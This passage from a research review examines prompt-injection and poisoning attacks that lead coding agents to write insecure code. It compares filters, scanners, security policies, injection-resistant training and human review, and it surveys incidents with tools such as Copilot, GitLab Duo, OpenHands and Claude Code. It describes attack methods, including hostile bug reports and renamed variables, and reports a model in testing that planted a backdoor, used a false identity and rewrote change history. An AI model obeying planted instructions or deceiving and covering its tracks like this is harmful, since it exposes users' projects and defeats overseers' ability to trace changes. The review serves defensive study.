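| Log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error returned by the service | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The agent was far more likely to follow the advice when it came as a direct response to something the agent had just done. The wording may partly explain this, because the text was written as advice about a failure, which suits an error message better than a general document. The comparison did not include the package attack, so it is unknown whether a document would have worked as badly for that purpose.

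### Why an implicit cue is harder to call an attack

When an error message contains an instruction to install an unknown package, anyone reading the record can find that instruction and explain what is wrong with it. The service may report a failure, but its owner has no authority to choose the project's dependencies. An agent that follows the instruction hierarchy therefore has a reason to refuse, even if it can't tell whether the package is dangerous.

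A renamed variable contains no instruction for an agent to refuse, and the agent has to read the names in a program to edit it. The new name may even be clearer than the old one, and an honest colleague could have chosen it with the same result. In the attack by Štorek and colleagues, the clearest evidence of bad intent would be the record of the search, which stays on the attacker's computer.

It is also hard to prove that a cue caused a particular flaw. An investigator would have to run the agent more than once both with and without the cue, because results can vary between runs. The agents that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested often produced a secure solution in one run and an insecure one in another, and the malicious file did not tend to make their solutions less secure overall.

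Bad engineering advice falls between these extremes. It is explicit, but some projects have legitimate reasons to follow it. For instance, a fast C program may leave input checks to the code that first receives the data. A rule saying so is dangerous only if that code doesn't make the checks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called the forceful version of the malicious file an attack in a third of its sessions, but never called the moderate version an attack, though both gave the same basic advice.

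Other results also suggest that agents are less likely to comply when a request sounds alarming. Codex and Claude Code never carried out two of Fu and colleagues' original requests, which were to loosen a file's permissions and to add a login key. They complied in 33% to 47% of runs when the researchers described the same actions as routine repairs. Munir and colleagues give a single example in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request for insecure code but wrote it when a comment in an unfinished program described the same goal.

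Recognizing an attack does not reliably protect the code either. In 18 sessions, an agent described the malicious instruction file as an attack in its reasoning. Security was worse than in the run without the file in three of those sessions and better in two. The agent mentioned the file in its final message to the user in only four of the 18.

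## How well filters, scanners and reviewers catch the results

A project can screen bug reports before its agent reads them, try to make the agent harder to mislead, or inspect the patch the agent writes. In tests on hostile bug reports, the better report screens and the better patch inspections each caught around half of the attacks, and the best combinations caught about 70%.

### Filters that read the bug report

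Przymus and colleagues ran their 51 hostile reports through several filters. The best was o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model prompted to look for anything suspicious. It flagged 24 reports (47%), including 14 of the 28 that aimed to put a flaw in the project's own code. GPT-4.1-mini, given the same prompt, flagged 12.

Ready-made safety filters did much worse. Two versions of Meta's PromptGuard, which looks for prompt injection, flagged three reports between them, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged five. Meta's LlamaGuard, which looks for harmful requests, flagged none. The researchers repeated that test on their own computer in case the online service was at fault, and got the same result. The total rose to 32 (63%) when a report counted as caught if any of the filters flagged it.

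They also ran the two OpenAI models on 100 genuine issues from the Requests project to measure their false-alarm rates. o4-mini flagged three and GPT-4.1-mini flagged 34. GPT-4.1-mini flagged a larger share of genuine reports than of hostile ones, which makes it useless as a filter with that prompt. Requiring the answer in a fixed format made o4-mini flag fewer reports. It then flagged 18 of the hostile reports (35%) and one of the genuine ones. These false-alarm rates are rough because they come from only 100 issues in one project. Three in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 9%.

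Even with a low false-alarm rate, most warnings can be false, because most bug reports are honest. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 reports are hostile. At the measured rates, o4-mini with free-form answers would catch about five of them and flag about 30 honest reports, so six of every seven warnings would be false. Rejecting flagged reports automatically would stop those five attacks but also discard the 30 honest reports. A person checking them instead might stop taking the warnings seriously.

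Cost is less of an obstacle. Checking a report with o4-mini cost about a quarter of a cent, a tiny fraction of what it cost to run the repair agent on it.

### Accuracy and F1

Trad and colleagues tested model judges on SWEADV, their set of rewritten bug reports, and gave the results as accuracy and F1. Accuracy is the share of all reports, hostile and honest, that a judge classifies correctly. F1 leaves out the honest reports that the judge correctly lets through:

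F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + attacks missed + false alarms)

When attacks are rare, accuracy can make a filter look better than it is. For example, a filter might read 100 reports, 10 of them hostile. It catches six, misses four and wrongly flags four honest ones. Its accuracy is (6 + 86) / 100, or 92%, and its F1 is 12 / (12 + 4 + 4), or 60%. A filter that never flagged anything would still have an accuracy of 90%, but its F1 would be zero.

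SWEADV has the opposite problem, since it contains 750 hostile reports based on only 150 originals. A filter that flagged every report would be useless in practice, but on that mix it would have an accuracy of 83% and an F1 of 91%, better than any of the judges.

The judges were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R. With a basic prompt, their accuracy averaged 44.5% and their F1 averaged 49.9%. A prompt that listed warning signs raised average accuracy to 62.3% and average F1 to 70.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an accuracy of 66.0% and an F1 of 74.5%.

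The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, but one can be calculated from accuracy and F1 if the judges read all 750 hostile reports and all 150 originals. On that assumption, the judges with the better prompt caught between 50% and 60% of the hostile reports and flagged about 1% to 3% of the originals. Nearly all their errors were missed attacks. On a project where one report in 100 was hostile, the same judges would average almost 98% accuracy but still miss nearly half of the attacks.

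Results also depend heavily on the attack. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 98.5% accurate on the researchers' rebuilt version of the older SWExploit reports. A filter that does well against a published attack may do much worse against a new one.

### Instructions that tell the agent to be careful

The easiest way to make an agent more resistant is to add a warning to its standing instructions. Peng and colleagues tested a one-sentence warning in mini-SWE-agent against their logging suggestion. The warning told the agent to avoid bugs and risky patterns and to keep things secure and private.

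| Model | Under attack | Under attack, with the warning | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 54.2% | 43.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.0% | 17.9% | 9.5% |

The change for Qwen3-Coder was one issue out of about 84. Kimi K2 improved on about 13 of 120 issues, which is more encouraging but could still be partly chance. The warning left most of the attack's effect in place for both models.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much longer instructions in *SKILLSHIELD*. SkillShield uses a language model to write a security policy of up to 10,000 characters from examples of known attacks or records of successful ones. The agent's operator puts the policy in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives at every step. The method requires no retraining and no second model to check the agent's actions.

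The researchers tested six models in mini-SWE-agent on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents. A single policy, written from known attacks to cover every type, cut the share of harmful commands that succeeded from 67.4% to 43.6%. The average severity of the malware that agents wrote fell from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale. A policy for one type of attack cut the success rate of harmful commands to 14.5%, but an operator would have to know in advance which type to expect.

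Part of the difference between broad and narrow policies came from how the model wrote them. When the researchers pasted several narrow policies together and cut the result to the same length, harmful commands succeeded in 26.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% when the model merged the same material into one policy. The model evidently left out concrete rules when it merged the material.

The broad policy was also less effective when the researchers reworded the requests. A version written from recorded failures allowed 40.1% of harmful commands in their original wording and 47.8% when the request came with a role-play story. Without any policy, 68.3% of the role-play requests succeeded. Some of the protection came from the agent failing to carry out harmful requests rather than recognizing the danger. With the version written from failures, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of these requests,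 but most of its attempts failed.

The policies written from known attacks caused almost no unnecessary refusals. On average, models refused 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds. Policies written from recorded failures were more likely to cause them, and one made Qwen3-Coder-Next refuse 16.3% of the tasks. The researchers counted only refusals, so it is unknown whether the policies made agents worse at finishing their work.

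These results probably do not carry over to hostile bug reports. RedCode's requests are harmful in themselves, and the study makes no claim about instructions planted in project files. On RedCode, LlamaGuard 3 cut the success rate of harmful commands to 42.7%, about as much as the broad SkillShield policy did, but it flagged none of the 51 bug reports from Przymus and colleagues.

### Models trained to ignore planted instructions

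A developer can also train the model itself to resist prompt injection. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence of this kind. Both methods mark the user's request as trusted and everything the agent reads from outside as untrusted. During training, the model sees untrusted text containing a planted instruction, along with one answer that ignores the instruction and one that follows it, and learns to prefer the answer that ignores it.

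Meta-SecAlign also keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so that it doesn't lose its general abilities. The trouble is that the original model often obeys planted instructions, so this pulls the new model back towards the behaviour that the training is supposed to remove. SecPO uses a different reference point, which is what the original model would do if nobody had planted the instruction. For each example, training minimizes

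−log σ(β log[π(good | attacked) / π₀(good | clean)] − β log[π(bad | attacked) / π₀(bad | clean)])

π(good | attacked) is the probability that the model in training gives the good answer to the attacked input, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the original model's behaviour counts. Meta-SecAlign's version computes π₀ from the attacked input as well.

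The researchers also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, software made 240 attempts to find planted text that worked against the model as it was learning. They ran this search with a small Llama model, then reused the saved examples to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

In a test of simple instructions where the attacker had up to 800 attempts at each task, attacks succeeded on 93.7% of tasks against the Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen3.6-27B. Training on stronger attacks lowered this to 60.9%, and adding the new formula lowered it further to 13.3%. The model's average score on six tests of general ability stayed at about 89%.

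The next table shows results for agents, including the researchers' own tests of two commercial models. The AgentDojo and DTaP-Bench figures are attack success rates, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks completed on AgentDyn, where the agent must use information from untrusted sources to decide what to do.

| Model | AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts per task | DTaP-Bench, fixed attacks | AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack |
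|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 81.3% | 50.8% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | 45.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 8.8% | 7.6% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 20.8% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | – | 2.2% | 70.0% |

The AgentDojo test had 80 pairs of user tasks and attacks, so SecPO's 8.8% is seven successful attacks and GPT-5.5's 11.3% is nine, too close to rank them. On DTaP-Bench, with 1,838 cases, the difference is much too large to be due to chance, though the models ran in different scaffolds. Claude Opus 5.0 was the hardest to attack there, but the researchers found that it often refused legitimate AgentDyn tasks. Attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a commercial model, succeeded for 90% of the AgentDojo pairs.

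None of these figures measures how often agents produce insecure code. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the agent uses a tool as the attacker wanted, for example to send a message. Programming is only one of the 12 kinds of work in DTaP-Bench, which also covers medical diagnosis and web browsing.

One of the 140 attacks that still succeeded against SecPO on DTaP-Bench involved insecure code. The user asked the agent to repair a Python installation, and the project's README file contained an unrelated request. The agent repaired the installation but also wrote and ran a small program that used MD5, an outdated hashing method. In 75 of the 140 cases, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

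Bug reports are harder for this kind of training to handle, because SecPO assumes that the agent knows which text to trust and should ignore any instructions in the rest. The training offers no protection against a bug report that the scaffold marks as trusted, but if the report is marked as untrusted, the agent may ignore a legitimate request about how the software should behave. The AgentDyn result is encouraging because it shows that a model trained this way can still use facts from untrusted text. However, the researchers exclude cases where the agent should follow an outside instruction that fits the user's request, and they call handling those cases reliably an open problem. They also name false bug reports as a likely future attack.

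### Checks on the finished patch

In the study by Przymus and colleagues, CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches. GitHub Copilot's automatic review made a security-related comment on 30 of them (59%), including 18 of the 28 that targeted the project's own code.

The figure of 30 includes comments that Copilot marks as low-confidence and hides until the reader asks to see them. The paper's table lists 15 patches with a visible security comment beside the code and one with a security comment in the general review, so a maintainer who didn't open the hidden comments would have seen a warning on at most 16 patches (31%). At most two of the 14 patches meant to undo a security fix had a visible warning. The researchers didn't report how often Copilot makes such comments on honest patches.

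The best report filter and Copilot's review together caught 35 of the 51 attacks (69%), including 21 of the 28 aimed at the project's code. Using all the filters with Copilot caught 37 (73%), but would also combine the false alarms from every filter. Also running the project's tests caught only two or three more attacks.

Trad and colleagues tested scanners and judges on patches that had passed their tests. Some judges read the patch and the scanners' findings, and others also read the bug report. The table shows averages over the three models that wrote the patches. Its last two columns are estimates calculated from accuracy and F1.

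| Check | Accuracy | F1 | Vulnerable patches caught | Honest patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 29.3% | 20.5% | 12% | 1% |
| Semgrep | 49.5% | 53.4% | 37% | Near 0% |
| Judges reading patch and scan, average of four | 55.4% | 61.8% | 45% | 5% |
| Judges reading report, patch and scan, average of four | 65.9% | 72.4% | 58% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading report, patch and scan | 75.8% | 82.3% | 70% | 4% |
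| Flagging every patch | 80% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

The estimates assume that each check covered every passing patch that was vulnerable and every passing patch for an unaltered report. For GPT-5 mini, these were about 394 vulnerable patches and 83 patches for unaltered reports. The assumption is probably right, because the same calculation reproduces the detection rates the paper gives for Bandit and Semgrep. The false-alarm estimates are less certain than the detection rates because they are based on far fewer patches.

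By these estimates, the judges flagged about one in 20 honest patches, far fewer than the half that random guessing would flag, although Trad and colleagues describe their 55.4% accuracy as only slightly better than chance. Semgrep's warnings were almost always right, despite its overall accuracy of 49.5%. It also raised few warnings on ordinary fixes in the study by Sajadi and colleagues. A project has little to lose by running Semgrep, as long as nobody treats the absence of a warning as proof that a patch is safe.

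According to the paper, the best judge failed to detect almost 25% of the attacks, but that figure is its overall error rate. The judge probably missed closer to 30% of the vulnerable patches.

Giving the judges the bug report along with the patch raised the estimated share of vulnerable patches they caught from 45% to 58%, and apparently reduced false alarms too. GPT-4o hardly improved, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from about 46% to 70%. These judges are no longer the strongest models available, so newer models might do better, though the attacks could also improve.

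### What human reviewers can add

A person has to decide what to do with most of these warnings. Przymus and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved, but they didn't test how well maintainers can tell hostile reports from honest ones. The two experts who judged the patches knew the goal of each attack, which a maintainer wouldn't.

Reviewers also have little time. Przymus and colleagues cite open-source maintainers who already feel overwhelmed by reports written by language models, most of them submitted without bad intent. A filter could help maintainers decide which reports to read first. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, o4-mini would flag about 35 for close reading. But the roughly five hostile reports it missed would be among the other 965, which would probably get less attention than they do now.

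## Incidents and field evidence from deployed tools

Almost all the attacks described so far took place in experiments. Nine searches of English-language web and news pages, up to early December 2026, found no documented case in which an outsider's text led a deployed agent to write a vulnerability into a real project. Only one search was specifically for such a case. The searches may have missed one, since they did not cover vulnerability databases, academic preprints or the details of the 2025 compromises of Amazon's Q coding assistant and the build tool Nx.

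Related harm is well documented. The table sorts the nearest cases by outcome, and some appear in more than one row.

| Outcome | Demonstrations by researchers | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | GitHub Copilot, August 2025 | None found |
| Untrusted dependency | GitLab Duo, May 2025; unclaimed package names, August 2026 | Crypto-trading project, February 2026 |
| Stolen data | GitLab Duo, May 2025; GitHub Copilot, 2025 and February 2026; OpenHands, August 2025; Claude Code, 2026 | Software company, September 2026 |
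| Commands run | Cursor, 2025; OpenHands, August 2025; Claude Code and Codex, July 2026; plugins for four agents, September 2026 | Cline, February 2026; poisoned skills |

### A backdoor in a demonstration project

The attack in Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (August 2025) comes closest to those in the experiments. The security company showed that an issue filed by an outsider could lead GitHub's Copilot coding agent to open a pull request containing a backdoor, a hidden way into the finished program. The researchers owned the project and played the maintainer. Their test shows that the attack could work on a commercial product, but not how often it would work or whether a real maintainer would have merged the change. The post includes no response from GitHub.

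GitLab's assistant, Duo, had a similar weakness. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes how text planted in a project could change the code that Duo suggested to other users and make it recommend a malicious package, though a user still had to accept the suggestion. An attacker could also get Duo to describe a malicious change as safe, which is a problem for any project that also uses Duo as a reviewer. Legit Security reported the weaknesses on 12 February 2025 and published them on 22 May, after GitLab had confirmed and fixed them.

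### Packages from outsiders

In the closest real attack, a commit on 28 February 2026 added an attacker's package to openpaw-graveyard, a working open-source program that trades cryptocurrency. The project's history lists Claude Opus as a co-author. ReversingLabs, a security company, traced the package to a campaign that it attributes to a North Korean group. The package contained no malicious code itself, but it brought in a second package that stole secrets and could give the attackers access to users' crypto wallets. The campaign published more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months. When the npm registry removed one package in October 2025, the attackers released a replacement the same day.

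ReversingLabs infers from the number of packages and the way their documentation promotes them that the attackers wrote the documentation to appeal to coding agents. The commit shows that Claude helped make the change, but not whether Claude chose the package or its user asked for it. A little more evidence comes from January 2026, when an agent posting on Moltbook, a site for AI agents, explained that the same package had a function it needed. If the documentation did persuade Claude, an outsider's text led a deployed agent to put malicious code into a real project. Even so, the agent would have added someone else's code rather than written a flaw of its own, so the first row of the table has no real attack.

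In August 2026, researchers at an Israeli startup reported on 8,265 files that companies publish to help AI models use their documentation. According to a press account quoted in Schneier (2026), *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, 120 of the files (1.5%) pointed to at least one package or internet domain that nobody had registered. A stranger could register one of those package names, and an agent following the file could then easily install the stranger's package. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports 227 affected install commands.

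The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when someone ran them. The first contact came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs started each installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent. None of the three companies responded to requests for comment before publication.

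These installations were on machines belonging to companies that had not agreed to a test, so they are stronger field evidence than a demonstration on a researcher's own project. They don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the files without installing anything. They also don't show whether any agent added a package to the software its company distributes.

The instructions came from legitimate companies. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists simple explanations for the unclaimed names, such as copying errors, abandoned packages and documentation in which a model had invented a name. Labelling text by its author would therefore not help an agent here, because the author is trustworthy but the package's owner is not.

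It is unclear whether an attacker had already used one of these names. 三村 (2026) writes in a Japanese report, *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, that a malicious package turned up in connection with Clerk, which provides login services. But the researchers, as quoted in English, said that the name in the Clerk case was missing from the registry.

An invented name can also spread widely before anyone registers it. A researcher at the security company Aikido found that a name made up by a language model had reached 237 repositories through copied skill files, and registered it before an attacker could.

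### Stolen data and commands run

Most demonstrations on live products ended with stolen data or with the agent running an attacker's commands. Several involved GitHub Copilot. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, Khan showed that public issues could expose a project's secrets through Copilot's coding agent, which GitHub released in preview in May 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that text in an issue could make Copilot leak an access token when a user opened the issue in Codespaces, GitHub's online programming environment.

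OpenHands, one of the scaffolds used in the experiments, had both kinds of problem. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, a security blog post, describes how text on a web page led the agent to download and run malware. Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that the same attack had worked on Anthropic's computer-use agent in October 2024. A companion post, *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, describes the theft of an access token.

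The blog's author reported the malware problem privately on 13 March 2025, received an acknowledgement on 30 March, got no reply in June and published it on 10 August. Four days later, OpenHands set out its position in *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (Brennan, 2025). The company said it had seen demonstrations but no real attack, and it recommended isolated environments, network restrictions, automatic analysis of the agent's actions and asking the user for permission.

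Brennan argues that an attacker would first have to persuade a user to point the agent at compromised material, which he considers about as easy as getting someone to install a random package. His argument is less reassuring for a public project, where a maintainer may assign the agent an issue that a stranger wrote. The crypto-trading case also shows that strangers' packages get into projects.

Other companies responded faster. According to CyberScoop, the makers of the code editor Cursor learned on 7 July 2025 of a flaw that let attackers use planted text to run commands on a user's machine, and released a fix the next day. GitHub and the VS Code team fixed the weaknesses that a GitHub researcher had found in Copilot Chat.

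Similar problems were still appearing in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports a demonstration that the AI Now Institute published on 8 July. In it, Claude Code and Codex ran hostile code while reviewing an outside library for security, a job companies often recommend for such agents. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in their makers' own GitHub repositories. In Anthropic's case, an issue led to stolen credentials, and the company issued several patches and a public vulnerability number. Customers who had copied the companies' default settings could have had the same weakness.

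In September 2026, *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported a flaw that let a plugin's owner replace a reviewed version with malicious code in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. This was also a demonstration, and it did not depend on persuading the model. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their products, but Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when the flaw became public. Google retired Gemini CLI and directed users to another product.

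Criminals have also attacked coding tools directly. In February 2026, someone used a compromised publishing token to release an altered version of Cline, a widely used coding agent. CSO Online's *Compromised npm package silently installs OpenClaw on developer machines* (2026) reports that the update installed another agent without the user's knowledge. According to the security company Superagent, Cline replaced the package within eight hours and fixed a related weakness in its handling of issues 30 minutes after the weakness became public. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a campaign that reached agents through skills and malicious packages, and advises owners to treat a machine as compromised if the malware ran.

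*AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports Google's warning in September 2026 that AI coding tools had greatly increased the risk from outside software. The same month, Google's security company Mandiant described an attacker who had taken over an active session with a coding assistant. The attacker stole access tokens and spread a worm, a program that copies itself, according to *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026). Trent adds that the assistant had recommended a poisoned package. He doesn't explain how the attacker gained control of the session, so it is unclear whether planted text played a part.

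### Why a planted flaw is hard to notice and trace

To be useful to an attacker, malware has to take some action, such as contacting a server, copying files or changing settings, which security software can detect. A malicious package also has a name, so once one company identifies it, investigators can search for every project that uses it. ReversingLabs found the crypto-trading project this way.

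A flaw in ordinary code may cause nothing unusual until someone exploits it, possibly years and many releases later. Whoever finds it will probably take it for a mistake, which is reasonable because people and agents write the same kinds of flaw with no attacker involved. The project would then fix the code and perhaps publish an advisory, without investigating what the agent had been reading when it wrote the faulty line.

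If someone did investigate, the evidence might be gone. An issue can change after the agent reads it, and web pages and error messages may not be saved permanently. An investigator who reads only the visible issue can also miss hidden instructions. Khan found that a maintainer who assigned an issue to Copilot could not see the malicious text, even by retrieving the raw issue from GitHub.

Even an investigator who found the text would have to show that it was hostile and that it caused the flaw. An honest report can have the same wording as a hostile one.

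Some incidents involve no outside attacker. Trent describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public registry because it believed it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the package before the registry removed it about an hour later. Anyone who found the package without knowing about the test would naturally have blamed a criminal.

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes another case, in which the model spent 34 hours trying to plant a backdoor. When someone challenged it, it used a false identity and rewrote the project's change history, which investigators rely on to find out who added a piece of code.

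The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that no one has planted a flaw this way. Suppose investigators had a 1% chance of detecting each planted flaw and tracing it to an attacker. With 300 planted flaws, the chance that they would trace none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If they had a 50% chance of tracing each flaw, the chance that they would trace none of five would be about 3%. The true chance of tracing a flaw is unknown, but it is probably much closer to 1% than to 50%.

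Attacks that plant insecure code might be rare because the flaw has to pass review, reach a release and remain there until the attacker can use it, whereas a stolen token or wallet key is useful immediately. The real attackers described here mostly went after credentials or control of a machine.

### Records that would allow a count

Existing public records are better suited to malicious packages than to planted flaws. OSV's *MAL 2026 5385*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, identifies one package, lists the affected version and classifies it as CWE-506, embedded malicious code. An SQL injection that an attacker had persuaded an agent to write would normally appear under CWE-89, just like an accidental one. OECD's *GitLab Duo AI Vulnerability Exposes Source Code and Confidential Data* (2025) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Entries like this can help researchers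 count disclosures, but a count of planted flaws would need records of individual code changes:

- A copy of everything the agent read, exactly as it received it, with the author of each part. The copy would have to be stored where neither the agent nor the outsider could alter it.
- A label on each change that identifies the model and scaffold. ReversingLabs could connect Claude to the crypto-trading commit only because the project's history named it.
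- The agent's actions and the reviewer's decision, including for rejected patches. Otherwise a count would leave out attacks that a reviewer stopped.
- A link from each published vulnerability to the change that introduced it, so that an investigator could look up the other records.

To turn the count into a rate, researchers would also need the total number of outside reports that agents had handled, including harmless ones. Companies may be reluctant to keep or share all this data, because an agent's session can contain private code and passwords. The records would also not show anyone's intentions, so researchers would have to attribute some flaws to an outsider's text without deciding whether the outsider meant harm.

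## Rates with an attacker compared with rates without one

Nobody can yet count planted flaws in real projects, so estimates of how much an attacker raises the rate of insecure code have to come from experiments. The table lists the main results. It omits attacks meant to steal data or to make an agent use a malicious package, because those rates don't measure flaws in the agent's own code.

| Study | Task | Models | What counted as a flaw | Clean rate | Attacked rate | Both rates on the same tasks? |
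|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Real bug reports with one bad suggestion added | Four models in three scaffolds | Exposed sensitive information, per correct patch | 0–5.6% | 21.7–71.4% | Yes |
| Jenko and colleagues | Code completion with text added to each request | GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | The intended flaw, per completion | 22% | 73% | Yes |
| Schuster and colleagues | Code completion after data poisoning | GPT-2 | A weak setting as the top suggestion | 0–2.2% | 77.4–100% | Yes |
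| Aghakhani and colleagues | Code completion after data poisoning | A small CodeGen model | The intended flaw in at least one of ten suggestions | 3.75% | 20.4–41.9% | Yes |
| Tran and colleagues | Code completion by a poisoned model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | The intended flaw, per completion | 1.9–16.9% | 67.2–94.9% | Yes |
| Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller | C and C++ tasks with a bad instruction file | Three agents | An input still triggered the old flaw | – | Within 8 points of the clean rate | Yes |
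| Štorek and colleagues | Python tasks with renamed variables nearby | Eight models | Working code that failed a security test | 0% by selection | 52.3% | Yes, but only tasks the model had got right |
| Munir and colleagues | Web functions with insecure comments; ordinary Python tasks | Ten small open models | Any weakness of at least medium severity | 1.7–5.1% | 77.4–92.3% | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Rewritten bug reports | Five models in three agents | Reachable command injection, per correct patch | Not measured | 71–91% | No clean rate |
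| Trad and colleagues | Rewritten bug reports | Three models in mini-SWE-agent | The intended flaw in a correct patch, per attempt | Not measured | 48.5–54.0% | No clean rate |
| Przymus and colleagues | Hostile reports aimed at the project's code | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | The attacker's flaw, per report | Not measured | 82% | No clean rate |
| Sajadi and colleagues | Ordinary bug reports | Two models and four agents | A confirmed new flaw, per issue | 0.09–0.62% | No attack | No attack |
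| Wu and colleagues | Tasks built around a known vulnerability | Four agents | The known flaw, per working solution | About 72–76% | No attack | No attack |

Only the studies marked "yes" isolate the attacker's effect. They used the same tasks, models and check for flaws with and without the attack, so the difference between the two rates is due to the attack or to chance. Of the four studies of hostile bug reports, only the one by Peng and colleagues did this.

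In the comparison by Munir and colleagues, the rate of vulnerable code was 17 to 49 times higher with insecure comments, but part of that gap comes from the difference in tasks. The researchers point out that matched tasks can understate the effect of the comments, because if the surrounding code already contains the dangerous pattern, a scanner will flag the result whichever comment the model read.

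Ratios can mislead even when the tasks match, because a very low clean rate inflates them. Granite-4.0-H-Micro had the ratio of 49 because its clean rate was only 1.7%. Its attacked rate, 84.1%, was slightly below the average for the ten models. The version of the same model without instruction training had the highest attacked rate, 92.3%, but a ratio of only 21. The difference in percentage points better measures how many flaws the attack added.

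A rate of zero without an attacker is also less reliable than it looks when the study kept only tasks the model had already solved safely. A model that solves a task safely once may fail the next time without any interference, as the paired attempts in the instruction-file study suggest. Some apparent attack successes could therefore be ordinary variation.

### One suggestion, two models and three scaffolds

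An attack's effect can vary widely between models in the same study. In a smaller run with mini-SWE-agent, Peng and colleagues measured the share of issues that ended in a correct patch exposing sensitive information. Their logging suggestion raised that share from 0.8% to 54.2% with Kimi K2, but only from 9.5% to 19.0% with Qwen3-Coder. If the attack didn't change how often the models made such mistakes on their own, it caused nearly all of Kimi K2's flawed patches but only about half of Qwen3-Coder's.

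The table sets these figures beside the main run, in percent of the issues attacked.

| Scaffold and run | Kimi K2, clean | Kimi K2, attacked | Qwen3-Coder, clean | Qwen3-Coder, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, smaller run | 0.8 | 54.2 | 9.5 | 19.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent, main run | 2.7 | 38.9 | 5.6 | 15.0 |
| SWE-agent, main run | 0.0 | 21.2 | 0.6 | 43.0 |
| OpenHands, main run | 4.1 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 17.1 |

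Qwen3-Coder's increase in the smaller run, from about 8 issues to 16 out of 84, could be due to chance. But in the main run, which used 234 issues in the same scaffold, the increase was almost exactly the same, at 9 points, and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Attacks misled Kimi K2 more often than Qwen3-Coder in mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, but misled Qwen3-Coder twice as often as Kimi K2 in SWE-agent. A model's rate in one scaffold is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another. Even within mini-SWE-agent, Kimi K2's rate under attack differed by 15 points between the two runs, more than chance would normally produce. The choice of issues probably matters too.

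The smaller run also tested the one-sentence security warning without an attack. The warning cut Qwen3-Coder's rate from 9.5% to 1.2% (eight issues to one), though it had hardly changed the rate under attack. Kimi K2 went from one issue to two. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a warning may prevent some careless logging and still do little when an attacker uses a bug report to request that logging.

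Some attacks that appear to succeed produce little more insecure code than occurs without an attack. When the attacker's suggestion was meant to introduce a SQL injection vulnerability, 3.0% of the correct patches from SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 contained one, compared with 1.4% without an attack. The difference was one patch.

### Why the same attack scored lower in later tests

Chen and colleagues reported that SWExploit left a reachable flaw in more than 70% of correct patches with every agent and model they tried. When Trad and colleagues reran the attack, it succeeded in only 18.8% of attempts with GPT-5 mini, 23.2% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 26.4% with DeepSeek-R.

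The difference in denominators explains little of the gap between the two sets of figures. The agents in the rerun fixed about 95% of the bugs, so the flawed share of correct patches was still only about 20% to 28%.

Comparing shares of all attempts would hide the drop. In the original study, 8% to 39% of attempts ended in a correct patch with a reachable flaw, and all three results from the rerun fall within that range. But the agents in the original study fixed at most 48% of the bugs under attack. The fairest comparison is the share of all patches that contained the flaw, whether or not they fixed the bug. That share fell from 69–83% in the original study to 19–26% in the rerun.

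The published SWExploit material contained the hostile reports for only one of the five types of flaw that Trad and colleagues wanted to test, so they rebuilt the other four sets. Most of the reports in the rerun had therefore not gone through SWExploit's rounds of testing and revision.

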